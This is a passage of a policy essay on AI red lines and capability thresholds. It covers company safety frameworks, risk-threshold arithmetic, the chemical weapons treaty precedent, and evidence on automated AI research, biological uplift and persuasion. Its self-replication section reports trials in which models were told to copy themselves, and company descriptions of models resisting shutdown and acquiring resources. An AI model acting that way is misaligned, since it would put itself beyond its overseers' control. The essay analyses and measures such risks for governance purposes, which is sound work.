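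A report without a threshold doesn't require anyone to act. A company could report that the risk is unacceptably high, explain why it is releasing the model anyway, and break no rule. Williams and Freund expect such a report to provoke a weaker reaction than a pause would. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

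Outside observers would help with the self-reporting. Sanger (2026) reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that AI companies agreed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle, under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026. But a whistle-blower needs someone who is obliged to respond. Sanger also observes that companies discovered nearly all of the year's incidents of misbehaving AI agents after the fact. Such reports can help prevent a repeat, but they come too late if the first incident is catastrophic.

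A reporting duty also needs a threshold for what companies must report. Anthropic's reports cover an internal model only if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, so the company again decides what "significant" means. To remove that discretion, lawmakers would have to set a more exact threshold. They could set it low, because after a false alarm the developer would only have to file a report, not give up a product.

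## The case for fixed prohibitions with revisable tests

Most of the sceptics' complaints are about measurement. Someone can accept all of them and still want a permanent ban on AI systems that help people make biological weapons. On this middle view, governments make the prohibition permanent, while a technical body decides which tests and scores count as evidence of a breach and revises them as models change.

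Many people who campaign for red lines already hold this view. The Global Call's organisers want the treaty to include a way to update the technical definition of each line as the science develops. They point to the EU's Code of Practice as more flexible than the AI Act itself. This position is slightly at odds with their complaint that companies reinterpret their own limits.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is also compatible with agreeing on red lines now and improving the tests later. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, who took part as individuals. It describes risk thresholds as early warnings or red lines, often based on measurable indicators such as model evaluations, and suggests that even competitors may gain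 from sharing them. It also calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines" on loss of control. But it says researchers still have to develop practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and it calls AI evaluation an immature field. The document sets research priorities, not policy, and doesn't propose a body to revise the tests.

### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

If the tests can change, something else has to hold the line in place. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest starting from the harm. They distinguish a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, from a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe the harm may be. Their method has three steps:

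1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the ability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable level. That ability becomes the capability threshold.

CeSIA's plan for correcting lax company thresholds follows the same steps. The acceptable risk could stay the same for decades while the capability threshold moves. For instance, if every DNA supplier started screening its orders, a given model would probably be less dangerous, and the same limit on deaths would allow a more capable one.

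Other industries offer little help with the first step. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Few regulators have systematically weighed costs against benefits. AI may require this weighing because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry.

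### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a government will accept at most 100 extra expected deaths a year from people using AI models to carry out biological attacks. Its analysts estimate that, without AI:

- people make 10 serious attempts a year;
- each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success;
- a successful attack kills 10,000 people.

Multiplying these gives 100 expected deaths a year without AI. That is a long-run average, since attacks would succeed about once a century. Now let *u* be the uplift, the factor by which a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success. Then:

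*extra deaths per year = attempts × chance without AI × deaths per success × (u − 1)*

With these inputs, extra deaths equal 100 × (*u* − 1), which reaches the limit of 100 when *u* is 2. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to double an attacker's chance of success. Experts would still have to judge which test result corresponds to a doubling, perhaps a score of 60 out of 100 on a test of laboratory procedures.

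The derived threshold depends heavily on the inputs. Here is what happens if the analysts change only the number of deaths per successful attack:

| Deaths per success (invented) | Expected deaths a year without AI | Uplift at which the line is crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 times |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 times |

Because the inputs multiply, a tenfold increase in the number of attempts has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the chance of success or a tenfold decrease in the acceptable risk. A tenfold error is easy to make without a record of such attacks, and Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are this sparse, small changes in assumptions can greatly change a risk model's output.

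The derived threshold may also be impossible to measure in a study. Suppose 10% of people complete a harmless stand-in task without AI, and a model raises success on that task by the same factor as in a real attack. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. They would need nearly 15,000 in each to detect a rise from 10% to 11%. No model could reach a threshold of 11 times on that task, because success can't exceed 100%, so testers would need a harder task.

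The formula also assumes that an AI model changes only the chance of success. In the cyberattack models that Jackson and colleagues review, AI can also change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks and how much damage they do. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success in the example, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 400, three times the permitted increase, even though the uplift was exactly at the threshold. Risk models also cover only some of the ways an attack could happen, so workshop participants thought many of them give a lower bound on the risk. If they do, thresholds derived from them will be too lax.

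Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company could find that its capability threshold allows too much risk and keep the threshold anyway, because it has good reason to distrust the estimate or because the capability has large benefits. That is a sensible response to bad data, but it gives the company back much of the discretion that campaigners want to remove. One of their suggestions would limit that discretion by obliging a company that crosses a risk threshold to notify its regulator, which might have the power to veto a release.

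The method seems more useful for exposing a disagreement than for producing a number. Two governments that want different capability thresholds can check the inputs to see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about how many deaths are tolerable. Research might settle a disagreement about the number of attackers, but how many deaths are tolerable is a matter of values.

### Keeping the baseline fixed

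The example measures uplift against a world without AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, companies use several other baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can keep rising even though every model passes the test.

Suppose a regulator lets each new model raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the last one. After eight releases the chance would have more than doubled, which exceeds the limit in the worked example, and after ten it would be 2.6 times the original. A government that wants a fixed prohibition therefore also has to fix the baseline as the world without AI, even though that will get harder to measure.

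Whoever sets the limit also has to decide whether it applies to each model or to all of them together. If five companies may each add 100 expected deaths a year, the public could face 500 a year. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related danger: if baselines include the risk expected from competitors' future systems, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### The chemical weapons precedent

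The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already combines a fixed ban with a list that can change. Under the ban, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medical research, and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A state may therefore keep chlorine to treat water but not to fill bombs. A separate annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

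Novichok nerve agents weren't on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The attack still violated the ban, which covers unlisted chemicals too. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedule with the strictest controls, and the change took effect in June 2020. They didn't have to renegotiate the treaty because it has a simpler procedure for technical changes to the annex.

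An AI agreement built this way would have a similar advantage. If a model helped someone make a weapon in a way that no test covered, the developer couldn't argue that this was allowed because it wasn't on the list of indicators. But the Novichok correction came 20 months after the attack, and AI companies can release several new models in that time. The member states were also tightening the controls, so the episode provides little evidence about how well such a system resists pressure to loosen them.

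The parallel with chemical schedules fails because a model's abilities are harder to measure than a chemical's identity. A laboratory can identify a chemical from a sample, and a second laboratory can confirm the result. A model's ability has to be drawn out, and a tester with better prompts or tools may find an ability that the last tester missed. Bengio and colleagues note that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do. Once a chemical is added to a schedule, inspectors know exactly what to look for, but if "can double a novice's chance of success" is added to a list of AI indicators, testers still have to find out which models qualify.

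The convention also bans chemicals based on their purpose, while many proposed AI red lines ban a capability. A factory may hold large amounts of chlorine for a legitimate use, but a red line on capability would stop a model whatever its developer intended. A closer AI equivalent would ban using models to make weapons and list the capabilities that oblige a developer to declare a model and open it to inspection. Imperfect tests are easier to defend for deciding which models to declare, inspect or audit than for deciding which to ban, but such an agreement would be a weaker safeguard than most campaigners want.

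### Who may revise a test

Whoever revises the test can change what the prohibition allows. In the worked example, an official who cut the estimated number of attempts from ten a year to one would raise the permitted uplift from 2 times to 11 times without changing the prohibition's wording. Replacing the question set with a harder one could have a similar effect and would be less visible. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when their models crossed earlier thresholds or when regulations took effect. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to give companies another reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty in the inputs makes a low estimate easy to defend.

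The job could go to someone independent. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting the acceptable risk, and suggest that they check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing an estimate among separate assessors, who would judge how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen, producing it in quantity and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the total. Some participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them. The workshop's report adds that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it.

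Independent audits are hard to arrange. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes supposedly external audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating auditors assigned by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings. But only a few well-resourced organisations have the expertise and computing power for rigorous evaluations, so a regulator may have few auditors to choose from.

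An international reviser would face pressure from governments as well. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which synthesises many independent models, but they knew that working by consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. Governments of countries with large AI companies would have a similar motive.

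Published reasons would make a biased revision easier to spot. Jackson and colleagues describe a register that lists every assumption in a risk model, the evidence for it, and analysts' confidence in it. Workshop participants generally wanted revisions to follow substantive changes in the evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not just a fixed schedule. If the register were public, outsiders would see that the number of attempts had fallen from ten to one and could demand an explanation. The explanation might be incomplete, because the estimate would probably rest on secret intelligence. The participants proposed tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general structure of a risk model and trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details.

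Another rule could let the reviser tighten a threshold as a precaution but loosen one only on stated evidence. Suitable evidence might be a trial in which a model helped novices less than analysts had assumed, or proof that a new defence works. A company's complaint that the threshold had become inconvenient would not be enough. The drawback is that overly strict thresholds would last longer. Anthropic's laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, which under this rule would leave the threshold unchanged even if it was blocking a harmless model.

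The rule would have to cover replacement tests too, or a reviser could loosen the red line by switching to a new test. One check is to run the old and new tests on the same models. If a model fails the old test but passes the new one, the reviser has to justify the difference as they would any other loosening.

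## Can a red line be worded so that two testers reach the same verdict?

A rule for revising tests only helps if everyone reads the prohibition the same way. Drafters have probably tried hardest to be exact about automated AI research, where some companies' thresholds include numbers. Researchers have tested models for self-replication and still disagree about the verdict. To apply the best-known red line on persuasion, testers must judge something that no test of a model can show.

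### Automated AI research

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, quotes the safety policies of twelve companies as they stood in December of that year. A model would reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement if it was "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it caused a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Anthropic's highest level, described earlier, was two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year.

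Suppose a company's progress triples in speed and stays there for a year. The company makes three years' progress in one, well past Anthropic's line of two. OpenAI's line is five times the 2024 speed, and its example is a generation in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At three times the 2024 speed, a generation takes nearly seven weeks, so the company hasn't reached OpenAI's line.

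| Sustained speed-up | Years of progress in one year | Time for a 20-week generation | Over Anthropic's 2025 line? | Over OpenAI's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 13 weeks | No | No |
| 3 times | 3 | 7 weeks | Yes | No |
| 5 times | 5 | 4 weeks | Yes | Yes |

The table doesn't account for the companies' different baselines. OpenAI compares with the pace in 2024, while Anthropic compared with the average pace for 2018–2024. If, hypothetically, the 2024 pace was 1.5 times that average, Anthropic's line would be about 1.3 times the 2024 pace, and OpenAI's would still be five times the 2024 pace.

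Other companies gave no number. Google DeepMind drew its line at AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Microsoft drew its line at a model that can cheaply automate the whole research pipeline, "majorly accelerating" AI research. Two testers could easily disagree about whether a threefold speed-up meets either description.

The two companies' thresholds also trigger different responses. OpenAI would halt further development at its Critical level, as it would for cyber capabilities. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's February 2026 policy commits the company to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap once it reaches the automated-research threshold. To merge the thresholds, the companies would therefore have to agree on a response as well as a number.

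### Measuring the speed-up

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises "thresholds we can measure". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the self-improvement threshold doesn't meet that standard. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or specify how long "several months" is. It also doesn't say how to tell whether two releases represent equivalent progress, or how to recognise a superhuman research scientist.

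The essay also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch of how fast pre-training algorithms become more efficient. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so two testers who used opposite ends as their baselines would differ by a factor of about three before looking at a new model. According to the essay, most recent gains have come from later stages of training, for which the estimates are even less precise.

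The essay proposes instead halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body, though it describes two months as somewhat arbitrary. Testers could much more easily decide whether a model had crossed this line, because it specifies a measure and a value. But someone would have to assemble tasks that take skilled people two months, and probably pay people to complete them for comparison. It would also be a different line from the original, since a model can have a long time horizon without speeding up AI progress fivefold.

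### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Even a perfect measure of progress wouldn't show why progress had accelerated. In Anthropic's example, a company in a normal year triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

One company could reach 81 because AI systems found better algorithms that raised efficiency 27-fold, while computing power tripled as usual. Another could reach 81 by buying 27 times as much computing power while its researchers worked as before. Both would get the same score, but only the first has a self-improving AI system. Real cases would be harder to sort out, because AI products bring in revenue that pays for computing power, and human researchers choose which of the AI's ideas to pursue.

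Nobody can rerun the year without AI to measure how much AI sped up progress. A company could compare teams that use AI tools with teams that don't, but that would measure researchers' productivity. Anthropic points out that doubling their productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic's current wording, in force since July 2026, deals with attribution by setting a low standard of proof. The company would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it met if three things were true:

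- The company observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- That rate is double both what it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It is "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automated research, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.

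Two testers who agree on the 81 could still disagree about what is plausible.

This wording is more exact than the version Anthropic published in February 2026, which could be read in several ways. Anthropic clarified it in April after readers pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In July it considered a case where progress would have halved because good training data ran out, but AI tools made up the loss. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the overall pace would be unchanged. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, which it conceded "has proven difficult to operationalize".

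OpenAI made no comparable change in the first half of 2026, so the gap between the twofold and fivefold thresholds remained. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach, and the essay published that month quotes the same fivefold threshold that METR had recorded in December.

### One threshold, several readings

Anthropic's own staff disagreed about whether a model could meet one of the company's earlier thresholds, which was fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

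Anthropic then followed up with the five who had said yes. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it counted the final result as zero out of 16. It reported no similar check on the eleven who had said no, so it could have missed people who said no because they misunderstood the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

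In November 2026, Anthropic gave seemingly opposite verdicts on its current threshold on consecutive days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, in which Anthropic says it doesn't believe the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, the company told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

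Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows this. But a regulator would get a different answer depending on whether it asked about the model or the company. An outside tester could not check the answer about the company even by running Mythos 5.2 for months, because that answer rests on Anthropic's internal forecasts. Anthropic itself may not notice in time. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in an earlier version of the filing, the company admitted it had not always spotted a significant acceleration promptly and might miss one again.

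### Self-replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai put their verdict in the title of their December 2024 paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The researchers gave each model software for running commands on a computer and told the model to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success if the model created a separate, working copy without human help. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

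With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's success rate runs from about 19% to 81%. But the main dispute is whether what the models did crosses the line. The sceptical commenter on the Global Call's launch post thought it fell short. The Fudan models didn't have to steal their own files from a secure company, find a computer to run on, pay for it, or evade anyone trying to stop them. A person with the same files can start a second copy with a few commands.

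The red lines don't mention stealing or paying. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The Fudan researchers told the models to copy themselves. One tester could treat that instruction as authorisation and find no breach. Another could reason that a model able to copy itself when told to can also do so without being told, and find a breach. Both readings are possible because "without explicit human authorization" can apply either to the ability to replicate or to the act of replicating.

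Companies that define replication require much more. In the policies METR quotes, the coding company Magic describes a model that, when given its own files and prompted, could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies. OpenAI's description includes surviving, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, with or without instructions to do so. OpenAI lists this as a research topic and sets no threshold for it. The Fudan trials support at most part of Magic's description, because they didn't test whether a model could earn money to pay for more copies.

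*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead divides replication into component skills. It tested whether models could obtain money and computing power, get model files out of a secured system, install copies on new machines, and keep those copies running. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions were used. It could rent machines from cloud providers, for instance, but models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

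For those scores, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would have about a 50% chance of passing. Ten attempts may be realistic for copying files but far too generous for a break-in where the first failure would alert the defenders. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave a success rate of about 60% for the best models on AISI's replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023, but described success in real-world conditions as unlikely.

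Testers can agree much more easily on whether a model rented a server than on whether it "self-replicated". But AISI has no agreed rule for turning scores on such components into a verdict. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. If it could retry each stage until it succeeded, the figure would be far higher. Drafters would have to specify whether the model may retry and what completion rate would cross the red line.

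### Persuasion

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests banning the deployment of AI systems whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and that people use to manipulate large populations simultaneously. The ban applies only if both conditions are met. It would allow a model that is more persuasive than any human but only encourages people to get vaccinated. It would also allow a mediocre model that a government used to flood an election with millions of messages.

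*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) provides evidence on the first half. Researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debate champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations, which are a stronger measure than survey answers because giving costs the donor something.

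This is good evidence that AI systems can outperform some experts at some kinds of persuasion. Whether it satisfies "human expert levels" depends on which experts the drafters meant. A debate champion is good at winning arguments and a canvasser at getting donations, but a campaign strategist or a con artist may be closer to the danger. The wording also leaves open whether a model must beat the average expert or the best one, and whether it must do so in every setting.

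The results don't apply to the second half of the line, because it limits what people do with a system. Checking that would take evidence from platforms, advertising accounts or police investigations. Raising money isn't necessarily manipulation, because a person can be persuaded by accurate reasons. A tester who examines a model before release can't observe a use that hasn't happened yet, so the line as written can't be used to decide whether to release the model. It would help to split the line into a capability threshold that requires developers to monitor a model for influence campaigns and a ban on running such campaigns.

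A company could also set the capability half far higher. Before OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category, its Critical level was content able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests or nature, as the blogger thezvi quotes it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In an invented example, canvassers get money from two people in a hundred and a model gets it from six. The model is three times as effective, so it exceeds the Global Call's standard, but it falls far short of OpenAI's old one because 94 people still refuse.

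Google DeepMind still has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. As quoted by METR, the threshold is whether a model can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, leading to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This wording removes the comparison with experts but requires testers to estimate harm, and they would probably disagree about that at least as much as about the comparison.

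### How precise company thresholds are

Vague wording like this is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the same twelve companies' policies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest for thresholds described in words, at 50% each. For thresholds with numbers, eight companies scored 10% or less, often because they relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift". No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks.

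The grading also has limits. Two researchers each scored different criteria, and two others reviewed the scores. The team then revised them until little disagreement remained, so there is no figure for how often independent graders would agree. The team assessed what the policies promised, not whether the promised thresholds were good. The team is part of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy, which came third overall. The team graded the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the 2026 rewrite.

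Testers may still be unable to use a threshold that gets a high grade for precision. The graders singled out OpenAI's fivefold speed-up as one of the few numerical indicators, yet the May 2026 essay calls the same line "hardly falsifiable". Nobody has specified how to measure the speed-up.

xAI has the opposite problem. For loss of control, METR quotes its requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Any competent laboratory could check this and would probably get a similar result. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and it isn't clear what the score says about whether people could still control it.

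### What a decidable line has to state

A red line on capability must specify an actor, a task, the conditions, a baseline, a success rate and who carries the burden of proof for two testers to reach the same verdict. The table gives an invented line on self-replication that includes all six. Companies have already written most of these parts, but in separate lines.

| Part | Invented line on self-replication | Existing wording that supplies this part |
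|---|---|---|
| Actor | An operator who gives one instruction and no further help | OpenAI, biology: a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background |
| Task | Get a copy running for a week on a server the model has rented itself | Meta, cyberattack: break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish |
| Conditions | The model has its own files, a command line and $500; safeguards are off | Magic, replication: the model has its own files and a prompt to replicate |
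| Baseline | An ordinary copying program, which can't do the task | OpenAI, biology: the tools available in 2021 |
| Success rate | More than one attempt in ten | xAI, biology and chemistry: answers to fewer than one in 20 restricted questions |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher | Google DeepMind, loss of control: "we cannot rule out" that the model undermines human control |

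The baseline matters for replication because computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and a red line that every worm crossed would be useless. For weapons, some companies already set the baseline by date. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, so a model that had crossed the line could fall back below it because a competitor had released something just as helpful.

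Drafters tend to overlook the burden of proof, although it can decide the verdict on its own. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model had critical cyber capabilities. That model is over the line if the developer must show that it is below, but the same evidence is not enough if a regulator must prove that the model has the capability. Anthropic took on the burden itself in 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

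Suppose a laboratory tests the invented line with 29 independent attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate is no higher than one in ten, the developer needs the model to fail all 29. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above one in ten, a regulator needs at least seven successes. If the model succeeds between one and six times, neither can be shown. Two testers who agree on the wording and on every result can then still reach opposite verdicts, because one requires the developer to prove that the model is within the limit and the other requires the regulator to prove that it is not.

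## Does a test score show the danger that the line names?

Even when testers agree on a red line's wording, the test result and the burden of proof, their test can measure something other than the danger. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that most safety scores relate to real harm only through a chain of proxies. Halving a model's toxicity score, for instance, doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does. The paper also reports that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass/fail rates, which ignore how severe a failure would be. Researchers on persuasion could count real donations, but nobody can measure the harm from biological weapons directly, so most tests of this danger are sets of written questions.

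### Answering questions and doing laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them. When its developer, the nonprofit SecureBio, gave parts of it to about three dozen leading experts, they averaged 22%. The latest models score 55% to 61% without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models would therefore cross a red line set at expert level on this test.

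A high score on such a test is much less informative than a low one. Someone who can't work out why an experiment failed is unlikely to produce a virus, so a model that can't answer the questions probably won't help a novice produce one either. But a person who has the right answers still needs materials, equipment, manual skill and the judgement to spot bad advice. One organiser of a large laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that companies used to cite models' below-expert scores as part of their case for ruling out biological risk. Models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks, so companies can no longer make that argument.

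A test comes closer to measuring uplift when people take it with a model's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices computer-based problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had frontier models. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and even the low end implies that accuracy more than doubled. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many participants didn't know how to get the best out of them.

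### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a physical experiment with the same generation of models. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody received protocols or technical instruction. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured capability.

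The tasks used a stand-in virus to model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine completions, the researchers couldn't distinguish a model that cuts success by three quarters from one that more than doubles it.

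Some signs suggested that the models helped. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. To use more of this evidence, Hong and colleagues combined the success rates for all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

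Suppose a treaty draws its line at a doubling of a novice's success. The verdict then depends on the measure:

| Measure | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Over a twofold line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5% | Over 17% | More than 3 | Yes |
| Cell culture (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | No, and no model could be, because doubling 55% exceeds 100% |
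| Three core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Undecided |
| Typical task, combined estimate (Hong and colleagues) | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Undecided |

The combined estimate doesn't show whether the models cross the twofold line, because its interval includes 2. The interval also includes 1, which would mean the models gave no help. The researchers put the chance of any benefit at 85.5%. A roughly log-normal distribution fits that figure and the interval, and it implies about a 13% chance that the true factor is above 2. That chance is far too low to conclude that the models cross the line, but too high to conclude with 95% confidence that they are below it. The same data would be enough to conclude that they are below a threefold line.

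The trial was imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people per group.

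Larger trials are possible but slow. This one cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. It took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it ran.

### Why the novices failed

Some readers took the result as proof that hands-on skill, which people can't learn from text, protects against misuse. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found another cause in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA-assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments, which takes only analysis on a computer.

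In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials had ordered the right ones. But many had ordered several fragments, and only some of those were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part was perhaps 41%, rather than the 21% the original coding implied. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

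If bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could remove that obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift. That is plausible, but correct advice about choosing fragments is also a proxy, and only another trial could show how many more novices would finish. SecureBio also has some stake in the question because it develops the kind of computer-based tests that the trial called into doubt.

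In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio also make a stronger claim, that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial gives this mixed support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected, but few people in either group completed DNA assembly or virus production.

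The trial also covers only one threat model and provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise bad advice and may benefit from different AI abilities. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) claims that GPT-5's changes made a DNA-cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. A better protocol is probably most useful to someone who can already carry one out. Even for novices, the result could be wrong in either direction. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, which makes the trial easier than the real task. But they had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never showed the model a picture of their work.

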